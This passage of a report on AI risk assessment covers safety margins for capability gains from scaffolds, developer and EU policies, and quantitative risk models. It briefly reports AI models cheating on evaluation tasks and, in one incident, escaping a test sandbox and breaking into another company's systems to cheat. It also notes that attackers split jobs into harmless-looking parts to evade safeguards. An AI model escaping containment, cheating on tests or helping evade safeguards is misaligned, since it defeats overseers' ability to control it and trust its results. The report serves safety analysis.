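If a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back, so the interval is the whole time people will use the model. In the example, the margin over three years is 4.8 and the action level is 0.8%. Growth may well slow before then, but a developer would need evidence of that before choosing a smaller margin.

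### From a compute buffer to a calendar

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, had a sixfold buffer in effective compute between tested models and a capability threshold. Effective compute is the computation spent on training, adjusted for better algorithms. Later that year, Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer" specifically for improvements such as tools and scaffolds, in which protective measures would start at a capability level below the one considered dangerous.

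Their reason was that many more people can improve a model than can train one. They estimated that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost around $50 million, while the fine-tuning that some improvements require typically cost less than 1% as much as a model's original training. They did not say in their summary how large the buffer should be.

METR's example protocol for testing dangerous capabilities included a safety margin to cover further work by the developer before the next evaluation and improvements by outsiders, particularly if someone stole the weights. METR tried to estimate the size of this margin in its GPT-4 experiment, described earlier. The gain from better scaffolding was 0.36 in log-odds, though it could have been due to chance.

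METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies whose models are not yet among the most advanced. It has a company repeat its full evaluation once its models pass its early warning levels, whenever effective compute has grown fourfold and at least every six months. The six-month rule is meant to account for better tools and scaffolds, and METR cites Davidson and colleagues to support it.

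Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had almost the same rule. It required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation methods, which explicitly included agent scaffolding. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better metric. Testers also had to forecast informally how far results would rise before the next round of testing.

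By then Anthropic had dropped the sixfold buffer. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed the first year of its policy, it found that the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer, and that it lacked techniques to predict one with confidence. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation methods, such as choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but the review shows how hard it is to apply a numerical margin to a quantity that nobody can measure.

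The Frontier Model Forum says developers whose test results may become outdated can leave "buffer room for technique improvement", treat a result as valid for a limited time, or do both. But a developer that sets an expiry date without a margin is assuming that its tests missed no capabilities and that users won't find ways to get more from the model before that date.

### METR's six-month look ahead

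METR applied this reasoning to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025. It estimated that the model had an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR calls this task length the model's time horizon.

METR then estimated how far OpenAI's models might progress in the next six months. It was concerned about AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and about AI that can obtain resources and keep itself running without human help. Either could cause harm before its developer releases it to the public.

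The calculation had three steps:

1. METR resampled its data many times. Each sample gave a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a current time horizon.
2. It projected each sample forward, starting about 60 days in the past in case OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally before the release.
3. For each future date, it took the horizon that only 2.5% of the samples exceeded.

The result for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought that most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, and that a 20-hour horizon would still be too short for either danger. It concluded that the risk from further development was low if the trend held.

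The upper estimate is about five times the measured horizon. If the same ratio applied to another model, a measured horizon of about 4 hours would give an upper estimate of 20 hours. METR's method implies a safety margin, although METR did not present it as one.

METR also checked whether its testing had understated the model's capability. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. The model appeared to do worse with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold than with METR's, with a time horizon below an hour. Removing seven faulty tasks raised METR's estimate of the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting runs in which the model had cheated as successes raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR judged that none of this would change its conclusion.

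The conclusion also depends on assurances from OpenAI, which METR did not verify. One was that OpenAI had shared every elicitation technique and internal tool that it knew drastically improved performance. METR also acknowledged that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computation could break the trend, and that it had been making such projections for only about eight months.

An assessor can reuse the method but not the growth rate, because METR's trend includes new models and so probably overstates what later scaffolds would add to a single model with fixed weights. METR's trend is the right kind for deciding whether a company can safely continue development until the next review.

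### What companies and the EU require

Developers set out in their policies how hard to try to elicit a model's capabilities, what safety margin to leave, when to reassess, and which events call for an earlier assessment. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers these mainly through regular Risk Reports. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tests new products and decides on safeguards, and a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how it meets its legal obligations.

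Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "early warning" tests. The table describes the February 2025 version, which the company has since revised. The last column covers the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code |
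|---|---|---|---|---|
| How hard to elicit | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk; no set method | Best available scaffolds, highest settings, a version that rarely refuses | Appropriate scaffolds and other additions | State-of-the-art methods that match likely misusers and the expected use |
| What margin | No figure | "Appropriate" margins; no figure | An alert level below the threshold; no general figure | An "appropriate" margin; no figure |
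| Which dates | A report every three to six months | No fixed dates | Regular tests; no fixed dates | At least every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions |
| Which events | A significantly more capable model | New agents, significant new features, release of weights, unexpectedly large improvements | An exceptional increase in capability | A material change in the model, its tools, its run-time compute or its use |

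OpenAI has the most specific standard for elicitation. Its tests should approximate everything that the expected attacker could get out of the model, including through fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI also treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in real use, because scaffolds keep improving.

The EU Code explains most clearly what a margin is for. It requires companies to allow for under-elicitation and for capability improvements after the assessment, which correspond to the shortfall and the growth in the formula above. Google DeepMind links the margin to timing through an alert level, which should show when a model might reach a threshold before the next round of tests.

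None of these texts specifies the size of the margin, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether a company's margin is large enough. Each company could fix this by publishing its estimates of the shortfall and the monthly growth, along with the date of its next assessment. Outsiders could then recalculate the action level and dispute the estimates.

Some companies instead have a rule for cases of doubt. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Anthropic had a similar rule in 2025. Such a rule doesn't help if testers are confident in a low score that a later scaffold will raise, because it applies only when they recognise their uncertainty.

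One way to meet Anthropic's current threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic can therefore meet the threshold by predicting the doubling, before any test shows it.

OpenAI's framework may change. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

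### Whether a new tool or scaffold reopens an assessment

Under the EU Code, a company may have to update its risk assessment when a model gains access to a new tool. The company must update its report on the model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. The code's examples of such changes include access to additional tools, more run-time compute and new ways of building the model into products. A scaffold from an outside developer could therefore require an update if the company learns about it and the effect is large enough.

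OpenAI's rules are clearest for its own products. They cover a new agent if it substantially extends what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it. They also require a new assessment of an existing model if a significant new feature means the old report no longer reasonably applies. For scaffolds built elsewhere, OpenAI promises only to monitor new elicitation techniques and reassess its tests as needed.

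Anthropic no longer has a rule that refers to scaffolds. Its 2025 policy required a comprehensive assessment after six months of progress in elicitation, even for an existing model. The current policy requires a report outside the normal schedule only when Anthropic publicly releases a significantly more capable model or discovers that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Neither case covers a new tool for a model already in use.

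The Risk Reports partly fill this gap, because they appear every three to six months and cover every model that Anthropic offers to the public. But Anthropic does not commit to retesting older models in new scaffolds for these reports, so it could republish the original test results and still meet the timetable. An assessor reading a Risk Report should check when Anthropic ran each test and in which scaffold.

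Google DeepMind has also moved away from fixed intervals. In its 2024 framework, it aimed to test models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 version does not include either figure.

Words such as "significant" and "material" leave a lot to judgement, since thousands of scaffold updates appear each year and most change little. A developer could instead decide when to reassess by keeping a small set of tasks from the original assessment, running promising new scaffolds on them and recalculating the expiry date.

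Suppose the model in the example scored 20%, and its result was valid for 8.7 months. One month later, the developer finds that a new scaffold adds 0.5 in log-odds, which the original estimate of the shortfall didn't include. The result is now valid for another 3.7 months instead of 7.7. The developer doesn't have to act immediately, but it should bring the next assessment forward.

### Products that led to a fresh assessment

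OpenAI has reassessed risk when giving its models new tools. Operator, released in January 2025, could use a web browser by clicking and typing. Deep research, released the next month, could search the web for many minutes and write a report with citations. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists both among the releases for which OpenAI published safety findings. The tests for deep research included questions about why virology experiments had failed, with experts' scores for comparison.

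ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, combined both products and added a command line. OpenAI treated it as having reached the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk and switched on the matching safeguards. The company called this a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

These cases show that a developer can assess a complete product, including its tools, before release. They don't isolate how much the tools added, because OpenAI had also trained the underlying models to use them. OpenAI also built all of these products and could delay their release. None of the cases involved a developer reopening an assessment because an outsider had built a better scaffold for an existing model.

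### A margin in the wrong unit

A safety margin protects only against growth measured in the same unit as the margin. Anthropic's buffer was a sixfold difference in effective compute, which works well for deciding how much larger the next model can safely be. It works poorly for tools and scaffolds, because the increase in training compute needed to match their benefit varies enormously from task to task.

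In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, careful data cleaning combined with majority voting improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 2,000 times on two mathematics benchmarks, but only a little more than six times on two science and engineering benchmarks. A sixfold buffer would therefore be slightly too small even for science and engineering, and far too small for mathematics. Both figures include fine-tuning, so they overstate the gain from a scaffold alone.

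Log-odds have a milder version of the same problem. A growth rate of 0.125 a month on software repair is weak evidence of the growth rate on virology questions, and the same gain on two benchmarks can contribute very differently to a real attack. A developer should therefore estimate the shortfall, the growth and the threshold on the same tasks. If it has to use a growth rate from another domain, it should widen the range.

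METR's time horizons raise a similar question because they come from software tasks with clear scoring, and METR notes that agents usually do worse in messier real settings. For example, agents that could solve hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR therefore treats the time horizon as a rough upper limit on practical ability, which adds a hidden safety margin of unknown size. A scaffold that helped agents cope with messy settings could use up that margin without changing the benchmark result.

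### A test that has run out of room

A test is saturated when the best models score close to the highest possible result. Further improvement then barely raises their scores. Suppose 5% of the tasks in a test are broken and impossible to pass. A model that improves from 90% to 99% on the working tasks has gained 2.4 in log-odds, but its measured score rises only from 85.5% to 94%, a gain of 1.0. A developer that estimated monthly growth from this test would set its safety margin far too small.

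METR's projection came close to this limit. To find out how long a horizon its tasks could measure, METR imagined an agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. This agent would have had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR had therefore not shown that its tasks could measure a 20-hour horizon. If growth had followed the upper estimate, METR might have needed longer tasks to detect that growth.

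OpenAI explains that some tests can rule out a dangerous capability but can't establish that a model has it. A model that fails a test of basic laboratory knowledge probably can't guide someone through making a pathogen, but one that passes may still be unable to. Once a model passes such a test, the developer can't use it to measure how far the model is from the threshold, or to calculate a safety margin.

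The developer then needs a harder test, or it has to act as if the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic faced this choice over a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

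### A threshold already passed

Models now commonly pass a threshold, after which the margin below it no longer matters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) classed all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. They are already High there, so a better scaffold can't move them into that category. They were below High in AI self-improvement, so the margin there still mattered.

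Headroom also affects the distance to the next threshold. OpenAI's next threshold is "Critical", and if a model reaches it, the 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company concluded it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

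OpenAI's definition of the Critical level takes tools into account. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical if it is a "tool-augmented model" that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In biology, a model can reach Critical if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat when connected to tools and equipment. A model could therefore go from High to Critical without any change to its weights. Developers should calculate a new margin and assessment date for the next threshold as soon as a model passes the current one.

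Headroom also affects whether existing safeguards are still good enough. A developer may have accepted that a few users will get past them because the model was only moderately useful to those users. If a new scaffold raises the model's success rate on an attack from 20% to 50%, users who get past the safeguards can succeed two and a half times as often. Scaffolds can also make safeguards easier to evade, as in the espionage campaign described earlier. When a strong new scaffold appears, the developer should therefore use it to test both the model and the safeguards.

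## Putting the remaining headroom into a quantitative risk model

A developer can use a safety margin to decide when to strengthen its safeguards, but needs a quantitative risk model to estimate the harm if users gain more capability than the margin allows. Such a model links what an AI can do to how often people would use it in an attack, how often they would succeed, and how much harm each success would cause. Most published models take the AI's capability from a test and hold it fixed, so they leave out the headroom.

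### From capability to expected loss

Risk modelling combines two tasks, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines it. Modellers build a scenario, which sets out the steps that lead from a source of danger to a harm, and then estimate how likely the scenario is and how much harm it would do. SaferAI, the group behind the forecast of tenfold growth described earlier, has developed the most detailed method for AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe it. For deliberate misuse, the calculation is

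expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

If an attack needs several steps, its chance of success is the chance that the first step works multiplied by the chance that each later step works, given that the earlier ones did.

In an invented example, criminals make 100 attempts a year at an attack with three steps. They succeed at the steps 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, so 8% of attempts succeed. At $1 million per success, the expected loss is $8 million a year. A new scaffold adds 0.7 to the log-odds of success at the first step, which raises that step's success rate from 20% to 33% and the expected loss to $13 million. If the scaffold adds the same amount to all three steps, the expected loss rises to $20 million. If it also makes attempts so cheap that criminals make twice as many, the expected loss is $40 million.

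A general improvement in a scaffold probably helps with several steps at once. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, note that an AI that is good at writing malicious software is likely to be good at evading detection too. Most current risk models nevertheless treat their parameters as independent. One reason is the effort required, because the number of pairs that could be correlated grows quickly, from 10 pairs with 5 parameters to 45 with 10.

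### How published models set the capability input

In its risk models, SaferAI describes an AI's capability by the hardest benchmark task it can do. Experts imagine an AI that solves a particular task and all easier ones more than nine times in ten, but usually fails at harder ones. They then estimate each part of the formula for attackers who have that AI. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve relating capability to risk.

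The models rely on experts because no data connect benchmark scores to the success of real attacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier paper on the same approach, cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of expert estimates as a precedent.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyber attack, from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a state. They ran each risk model at two levels of AI capability. The "state of the art" level was based on published scores of 55% on Cybench for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.5% on BountyBench, a set of real software flaws, for OpenAI's o3 in Codex. The "saturated" level represented an AI that can reliably do every task on both benchmarks.

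Comparing the two levels shows how risk would rise with capability, but neither level is a forecast for a given date. If the published scores understated what AI models could do, the state-of-the-art level does too. The risk models for the amateur and the state attacker use the same two scores, although the estimators could account for the attacker's skill when they turned a score into a chance of success.

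The cyber models could accept a better input than a fixed benchmark score without being rebuilt. They are Bayesian networks, in which each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the quantities feeding into it. The benchmark score is at the start of the network. Murray and colleagues ran the models with fixed scores, but they note that a user can instead enter a distribution to express uncertainty about the AI's capabilities.

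In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues chose a network that stays the same over a one-year horizon because data are scarce. They acknowledge that the results depend on the capability tests being accurate. If testers failed to draw out what the AI can do, every risk model that uses the score will produce estimates that are too low. They expect that an explicit estimate of this problem would affect the results more than any other parameter.

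In SaferAI's 2024 work, Lifland and colleagues argued that any assessment of publishing a model's weights, or of having them stolen, should count the enhancements people will add afterwards. SaferAI's 2025 risk models do not include this growth in capability, perhaps because the 2024 estimates were so rough.

A different approach is to assess the worst plausible case from the start. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) adapts a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate the chance of rare accidents. Assessors take one capability at a time, hold the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible at the highest level the capability could plausibly reach, given the resources, reconfigurations and uses open to the system, which in principle include better scaffolds. They then place likelihood and severity in broad bands, typically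 a factor of ten wide, because they lack the data for exact figures.

This method allows for an AI exceeding its test score, but it doesn't estimate when the AI might reach the higher level. An assessor choosing between testing in six months and testing in a year needs a forecast with dates.

Jackson and colleagues write that modellers can account for change over time by including a separate value for each period or by modelling how attackers and defenders respond to each other. Both are feasible but require many more uncertain estimates. Modellers could instead keep the model static and update it often, but the workshop's participants worried that the field has too few people and too little money to keep up.

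A simpler compromise is to make only the capability input depend on time. This adds two estimates, the average gain and its spread, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

### Replacing the score with a distribution

In this hypothetical example, a model succeeds at 20% of a set of attack tasks (−1.39 in log-odds), and the developer's threshold is 50% (0 in log-odds). Forecasters expect the best scaffold that a typical attacking team can obtain to add 0.7 in log-odds over a year. They assume the possible gains follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. These figures are within the range of the measured gains in the chapter on forecasting.

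After a year the success rate averages 34% over the whole distribution. An assessor who looked only at the average would conclude that the model stays well below the threshold. But the team crosses the threshold if its gain exceeds 1.39, which is 1.37 standard deviations above the mean:

(1.39 − 0.7) / 0.5 ≈ 1.37

A normal distribution exceeds that level 8.5% of the time, so there is about one chance in twelve that the team will cross.

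The normal distribution also implies an 8% chance that the gain is negative, but a team whose new scaffold performed worse would go back to the old one. This flaw barely affects the chance of crossing, which depends on the upper end of the distribution.

The 20% starting point is also uncertain. If it comes from 100 tasks, its log-odds have a standard error of about 0.25. Combining this with the uncertainty about growth gives a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.25²), or 0.56, and raises the chance of crossing from 8.5% to 11%. A known testing shortfall has a larger effect because it moves the whole distribution up. On its own, a shortfall of 0.3 raises the chance from 8.5% to 22%.

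Defences may also improve during the year, so that an attacker needs more capability to do the same damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, which widens only if AI capability grows faster than human control. If better defences raised the threshold in the example by 0.3, the chance of crossing it would fall to 2.4%. SaferAI leaves such responses out of its cyber models on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders.

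The assessor can now put the distribution into the calculation of expected loss. If the same uncertain gain applies to every step of the three-step attack, the expected loss after a year is about $21 million, with a 5% chance that it will exceed $42 million. It was $8 million with the measured score alone. Treating the gains in the three steps as independent would keep the average near $20 million but make very large losses look much rarer than they are.

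### A different scaffold for each attacker

The gain also depends on who is attacking. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 article from a Washington think tank, compares the resources needed for a harm to a ladder. A novice starts near the bottom, while a state or a well-equipped laboratory has already climbed most of the way. The same AI can therefore bring the state or laboratory within reach of the harm while leaving the novice far short of it.

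Murray and colleagues sort attackers into five tiers taken from the research institute RAND. The table lists the resources each tier has in their cyber models. The last column gives an example of the set-up an assessor could assume for each tier.

| Tier | Attacker | Possible set-up to assume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | A popular public agent with ordinary settings |
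| 2 | One to three people with about $10,000 | The best published scaffold and a few repeated attempts |
| 3 | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | A specialist scaffold, a large token budget and a practice copy of the target |
| 4 | A leading state cyber organisation | A private scaffold that combines several AI models |
| 5 | A state's top cyber unit on a priority operation | The same, with more staff, time and private tools |

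An attacker's budget rules out some set-ups. The thousand runs in which Anthropic found the OpenBSD flaw cost almost $20,000, more than an attacker in either of the two lowest tiers could spend. As prices fall, attackers in those tiers will be able to afford the same method, and the assessor has to recalculate their chances of success even if nobody has written a new scaffold.

### The best of many teams

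The 8.5% is the chance for one team. If ten teams work independently and each has the same chance q of crossing, the chance that at least one of them crosses is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ = 1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

The arithmetic is the same as for repeated attempts at a task. The largest of ten independent gains averages 1.47, which is enough to cross the threshold, so the average forecast is a poor guide to the best team's gain.

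Real teams are not independent, because they use the same AI model, read the same papers and face the same obstacles. If the model can't do one of the steps, all ten teams will fail. An error in the original score also shifts the estimate for every team in the same direction.

To include this, the assessor can split each team's gain into a shared part and a separate part:

gain = 0.7 + 0.5 × (√ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × E)

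Z is a random number that all the teams share, and E is one that each team draws separately. Both come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation ρ runs from 0, for independent teams, to 1, for teams that always get the same result.

| Correlation between teams | Chance that at least one of ten crosses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 23% |
| 1 | 8.5% |

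Nobody has measured this correlation for attacking teams. An assessor could estimate it roughly by asking several groups to independently build scaffolds for the same model, then comparing their gains across many tasks. Open hacking competitions like the ones Palisade ran are one way to find such groups.

Copying, unlike shared obstacles, doesn't change the chance that some team crosses the threshold, but it greatly increases the number of attackers who benefit. If one team crosses and publishes its scaffold, the other nine can use it the next day. In the formula for expected loss, publication extends the higher chance of success from that team's attempts to everyone's.

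### Recalculating at each new assessment

If the developer reassesses the model after six months, the expected gain by then is 0.35, half the yearly figure. The standard deviation falls only to 0.35, because independent surprises partly cancel over time and so it grows with the square root of time. Crossing the threshold before the reassessment would take a gain almost three standard deviations above the mean. The chance of that is about 0.2% for one team and 1.5% for at least one of ten independent teams.

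The 0.2% is less reliable than the 8.5% because it depends on the far end of the normal distribution, where a single unusual event matters more than steady progress. If there is a 2% chance that within six months someone releases a tool that adds 1.5 in log-odds, that chance alone is about ten times the calculated 0.2%. Similarly, Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme outcomes separately because they had asked experts about average values, which tends to understate risks dominated by rare disasters.

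The new assessment helps only if the developer uses the result. Suppose tests after six months, using the best scaffolds then available, show a success rate of 30%. The remaining distance to the threshold is then 0.85, and if growth continues as forecast, one team has about an 8% chance of crossing it in the following six months. The chance that at least one of ten independent teams crosses it is 55%, so the developer may need to act. If the tests still show 20%, the chance for one team remains 0.2%, and the developer can wait.

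The result should also change the forecast. A rise from 20% to 30% is a gain of 0.54 in log-odds, compared with an expected 0.35. The difference is only about half a standard deviation, so it is weak evidence of faster growth. Several gains above the forecast in a row would be much stronger evidence.

Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but most thought it should be updated when the evidence changes as well as on a schedule. Examples of such changes include a new kind of attack, a new test result and an assumption that has turned out to be wrong. The participants also proposed recording the evidence behind each assumption. An entry might state that the score came from a scaffold without web access, so that whoever maintains the risk model knows what to revise when attackers obtain a good browser tool.

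Studies of how much an AI helps people are too slow to repeat at every update. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using existing studies to estimate how benchmark scores relate to uplift, the ratio of people's success with AI to their success without it. Developers could then predict a new model's uplift from its scores and run a full study when the prediction exceeded a set limit. The same method could cover a new scaffold if testers reran the benchmarks with it. But a relationship learned from people using a chatbot may not hold for people supervising an agent, so the first few predictions for agents would need checking.

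### Which input matters most

The table shows how changing one input in the example affects the chance of crossing within a year. The last row gives the chance of crossing before a new assessment at six months.

| Change to the example | One team | Ten independent teams |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 8.5% | 59% |
| Average gain of 0.4 | 2.4% | 22% |
| Average gain of 1.0 | 22% | 92% |
| Standard deviation of 0.3 | 1.1% | 11% |
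| Standard deviation of 0.7 | 16% | 83% |
| New assessment after six months | 0.2% | 1.5% |

The time between assessments has the largest effect, and the developer controls that time unless it has published the weights. Among the inputs that assessors must estimate, the average gain matters most for a single team. A testing shortfall of 0.3 has the same effect as raising the average gain by 0.3. Because testers can reduce the shortfall before release, extra work on elicitation is often the easiest way to improve the forecast.

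With many teams, the number of teams and the correlation between them matter about as much as the average gain. An assessor who knows the average gain precisely but not the correlation can only narrow the chance for ten teams to between 8.5% and 59%.

### Routes to harm that the model leaves out

Widening the distribution in the capability forecast raises the estimated probability that steps in the risk model succeed, but it can't add a step or a scenario. If a tool opens a route to harm that the model doesn't include, the calculated risk will be too low even if the capability forecast is generous.

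The problem is worse when a model multiplies a baseline number of attempts by the increase from AI. If nobody currently attempts an attack, the result is zero however large the increase. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. In such cases, an assessor has to estimate the number of attempts without a baseline, which is much harder than estimating how far AI will raise an existing number.

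The choice of scenarios also favours familiar attacks. The attackers, targets and methods in SaferAI's source lists combine into 560 scenarios. The modellers chose nine, partly because similar attacks had been common. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge this bias but argue that entirely new scenarios probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

About seven months later, in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, the models used a previously unknown flaw and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. All nine of SaferAI's cyber risk models begin with a human attacker, so none could have given this event a probability. The incident shows that new scenarios can appear within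 the period a risk model covers, though one incident doesn't show that they make up a large share of the risk.

A biological design model is an example of a tool that could add a step. CSIS reports that in August 2026 researchers used AI models trained on genetic sequences to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. The project needed expert researchers and extensive laboratory work, so it doesn't put such designs within a novice's reach. But if a developer connected such a model to a general agent, the agent could attempt a task that its risk assessment may never have included.

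The most direct remedy is to reserve some probability for scenarios that nobody has listed. Engineers call this a leak term. If a model contains several separate routes to the same harm, with chances p₁, p₂ and so on, the total is

P = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

With two routes of 5% each and no leak, the total is 9.8%. A leak of 3% raises it to 12.5%. In its methodology, SaferAI recognises the need for a leak term but sets it to zero for simplicity.

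Choosing the size of the leak is difficult. An assessor could count how many of the past year's incidents followed a route that the risk model didn't contain. The leak should also grow with the time since the scenarios were last reviewed, because each new tool may open a route they don't include. For rare catastrophes there may be no incidents to count, so the assessor has to rely on judgement. Wisakanto and colleagues advise leaving an "ample buffer" for risks that nobody has thought of, but they don't specify its size.

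Modellers can also restrict what people use the results for. Jackson and colleagues explain that a model with missing scenarios gives a lower bound on the total risk. That is enough to compare two safeguards or find the step that most limits attackers, but showing that a system is safe requires an upper bound. For some harms, a developer might not rely on a probability at all. According to Jackson and colleagues, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends firm guarantees against events that society considers unacceptable, and probabilities for other risks.

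A qualitative review can find new routes to harm before anyone quantifies them. In the method of Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, its specialised knowledge, its connections to the outside world and the parts of society it could affect. A new tool is a new connection, so they would ask what harm could follow if the AI used it well or badly. They would also look for combinations, such as a design tool and an agent that can place orders. The review covers more routes than a detailed model of a few attacks, but examines each one less closely.

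### The objection that the numbers are guesses

There is good evidence for the criticism that a risk model turns a series of guesses into a figure that looks scientific. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how much AI raises the risk from one kind of ransomware attack, and compared their answers with those of a language model playing five experts. The total increase in risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases. The other eight cyber risk models use only the language model's estimates of AI's effect. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

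Nobody can check the most important predictions against experience, either. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the AI catastrophes these models are meant to help prevent have not happened. Jackson and colleagues add that more detail can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. The invented example has the same weakness, since moderate changes to the average gain move the answer for one team from 2.4% to 22%.

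The usual reply is that an assessment without numbers contains the same guesses, but nobody can check them. A statement that AI will "significantly" increase cyber crime is compatible with almost any outcome. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts ten times the damage and the damage hardly changes, its makers have a reason to review it. Experts can also see where they disagree when they use numbers. Two people who both call a risk moderate may find that one expects a yearly gain of 0.4 and the other a gain of 1.0, and they can then test an old AI model in new scaffolds to see who is closer.

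Some checks on a risk model are possible without waiting for a catastrophe. Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and their supporting reasons. The expert objected to all three. This shows that expert review can catch large errors, at least in cybersecurity, but not that the other nine probabilities were right. A stronger test would be to publish a prediction before a controlled trial of how much AI helps novice hackers, then compare it with the result.

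Another check is to build several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. If the models give different estimates of the loss but the same safeguard ranks first in all of them, a developer can act on the ranking.

The worked example supports a decision in the same way. In every row of the table, reassessing after six months would cut the chance that one team crosses the threshold unnoticed to about a ninth of the yearly figure or less. A developer can therefore justify testing twice a year without defending the 8.5%. A claim that the chance is acceptably low would be much harder to justify, because it depends on the exact figure and on the list of scenarios being complete.

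## Finding out what downstream developers have built, and responding

After a model's release, an assessor can check the forecast of later capability gains against what downstream developers have built. Nobody keeps a complete record, so the assessor has to combine several sources. If the gains are larger than forecast, the possible responses depend mostly on whether the model's maker still controls access to the weights.

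### What each source of information misses

The company that runs a model can see most directly what developers have built with it. A scaffold sends the model a description of each tool, so the company's usage records can show which tools customers connect and how many tokens they use on a task. The records seldom show whether an attack worked, because the attack happens on someone else's computer. They also don't cover copies of the model that run elsewhere. An attacker can also divide a job into parts that look harmless, as in the espionage campaign built around Claude Code.

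Surveys of published tools cover many models at once. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of UK AISI counted tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used open standard for connecting agents to tools. Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and a public registry, then used a language model to remove entries that were not real tools. This left 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

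The number of public tools grew 36-fold in 13 months, from about 4,900 to 177,000. Over the whole period, tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Tools come in packages called servers. The share of new servers with signs of help from AI coding agents rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. An assessor who looks for new tools once a year will therefore miss many of them for months.

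Published tools can give early warning. In December 2024 someone posted an unofficial tool that connects agents to Google Calendar. Anthropic added a ready-made version to its chatbot after four months, and OpenAI did so after eight. In a trial with British financial authorities, Stein also tracked servers that let agents make payments and found that the number of servers rose from 47 to 1,578 in 13 months. Assessors could track tools for laboratory work or finding software flaws in the same way.

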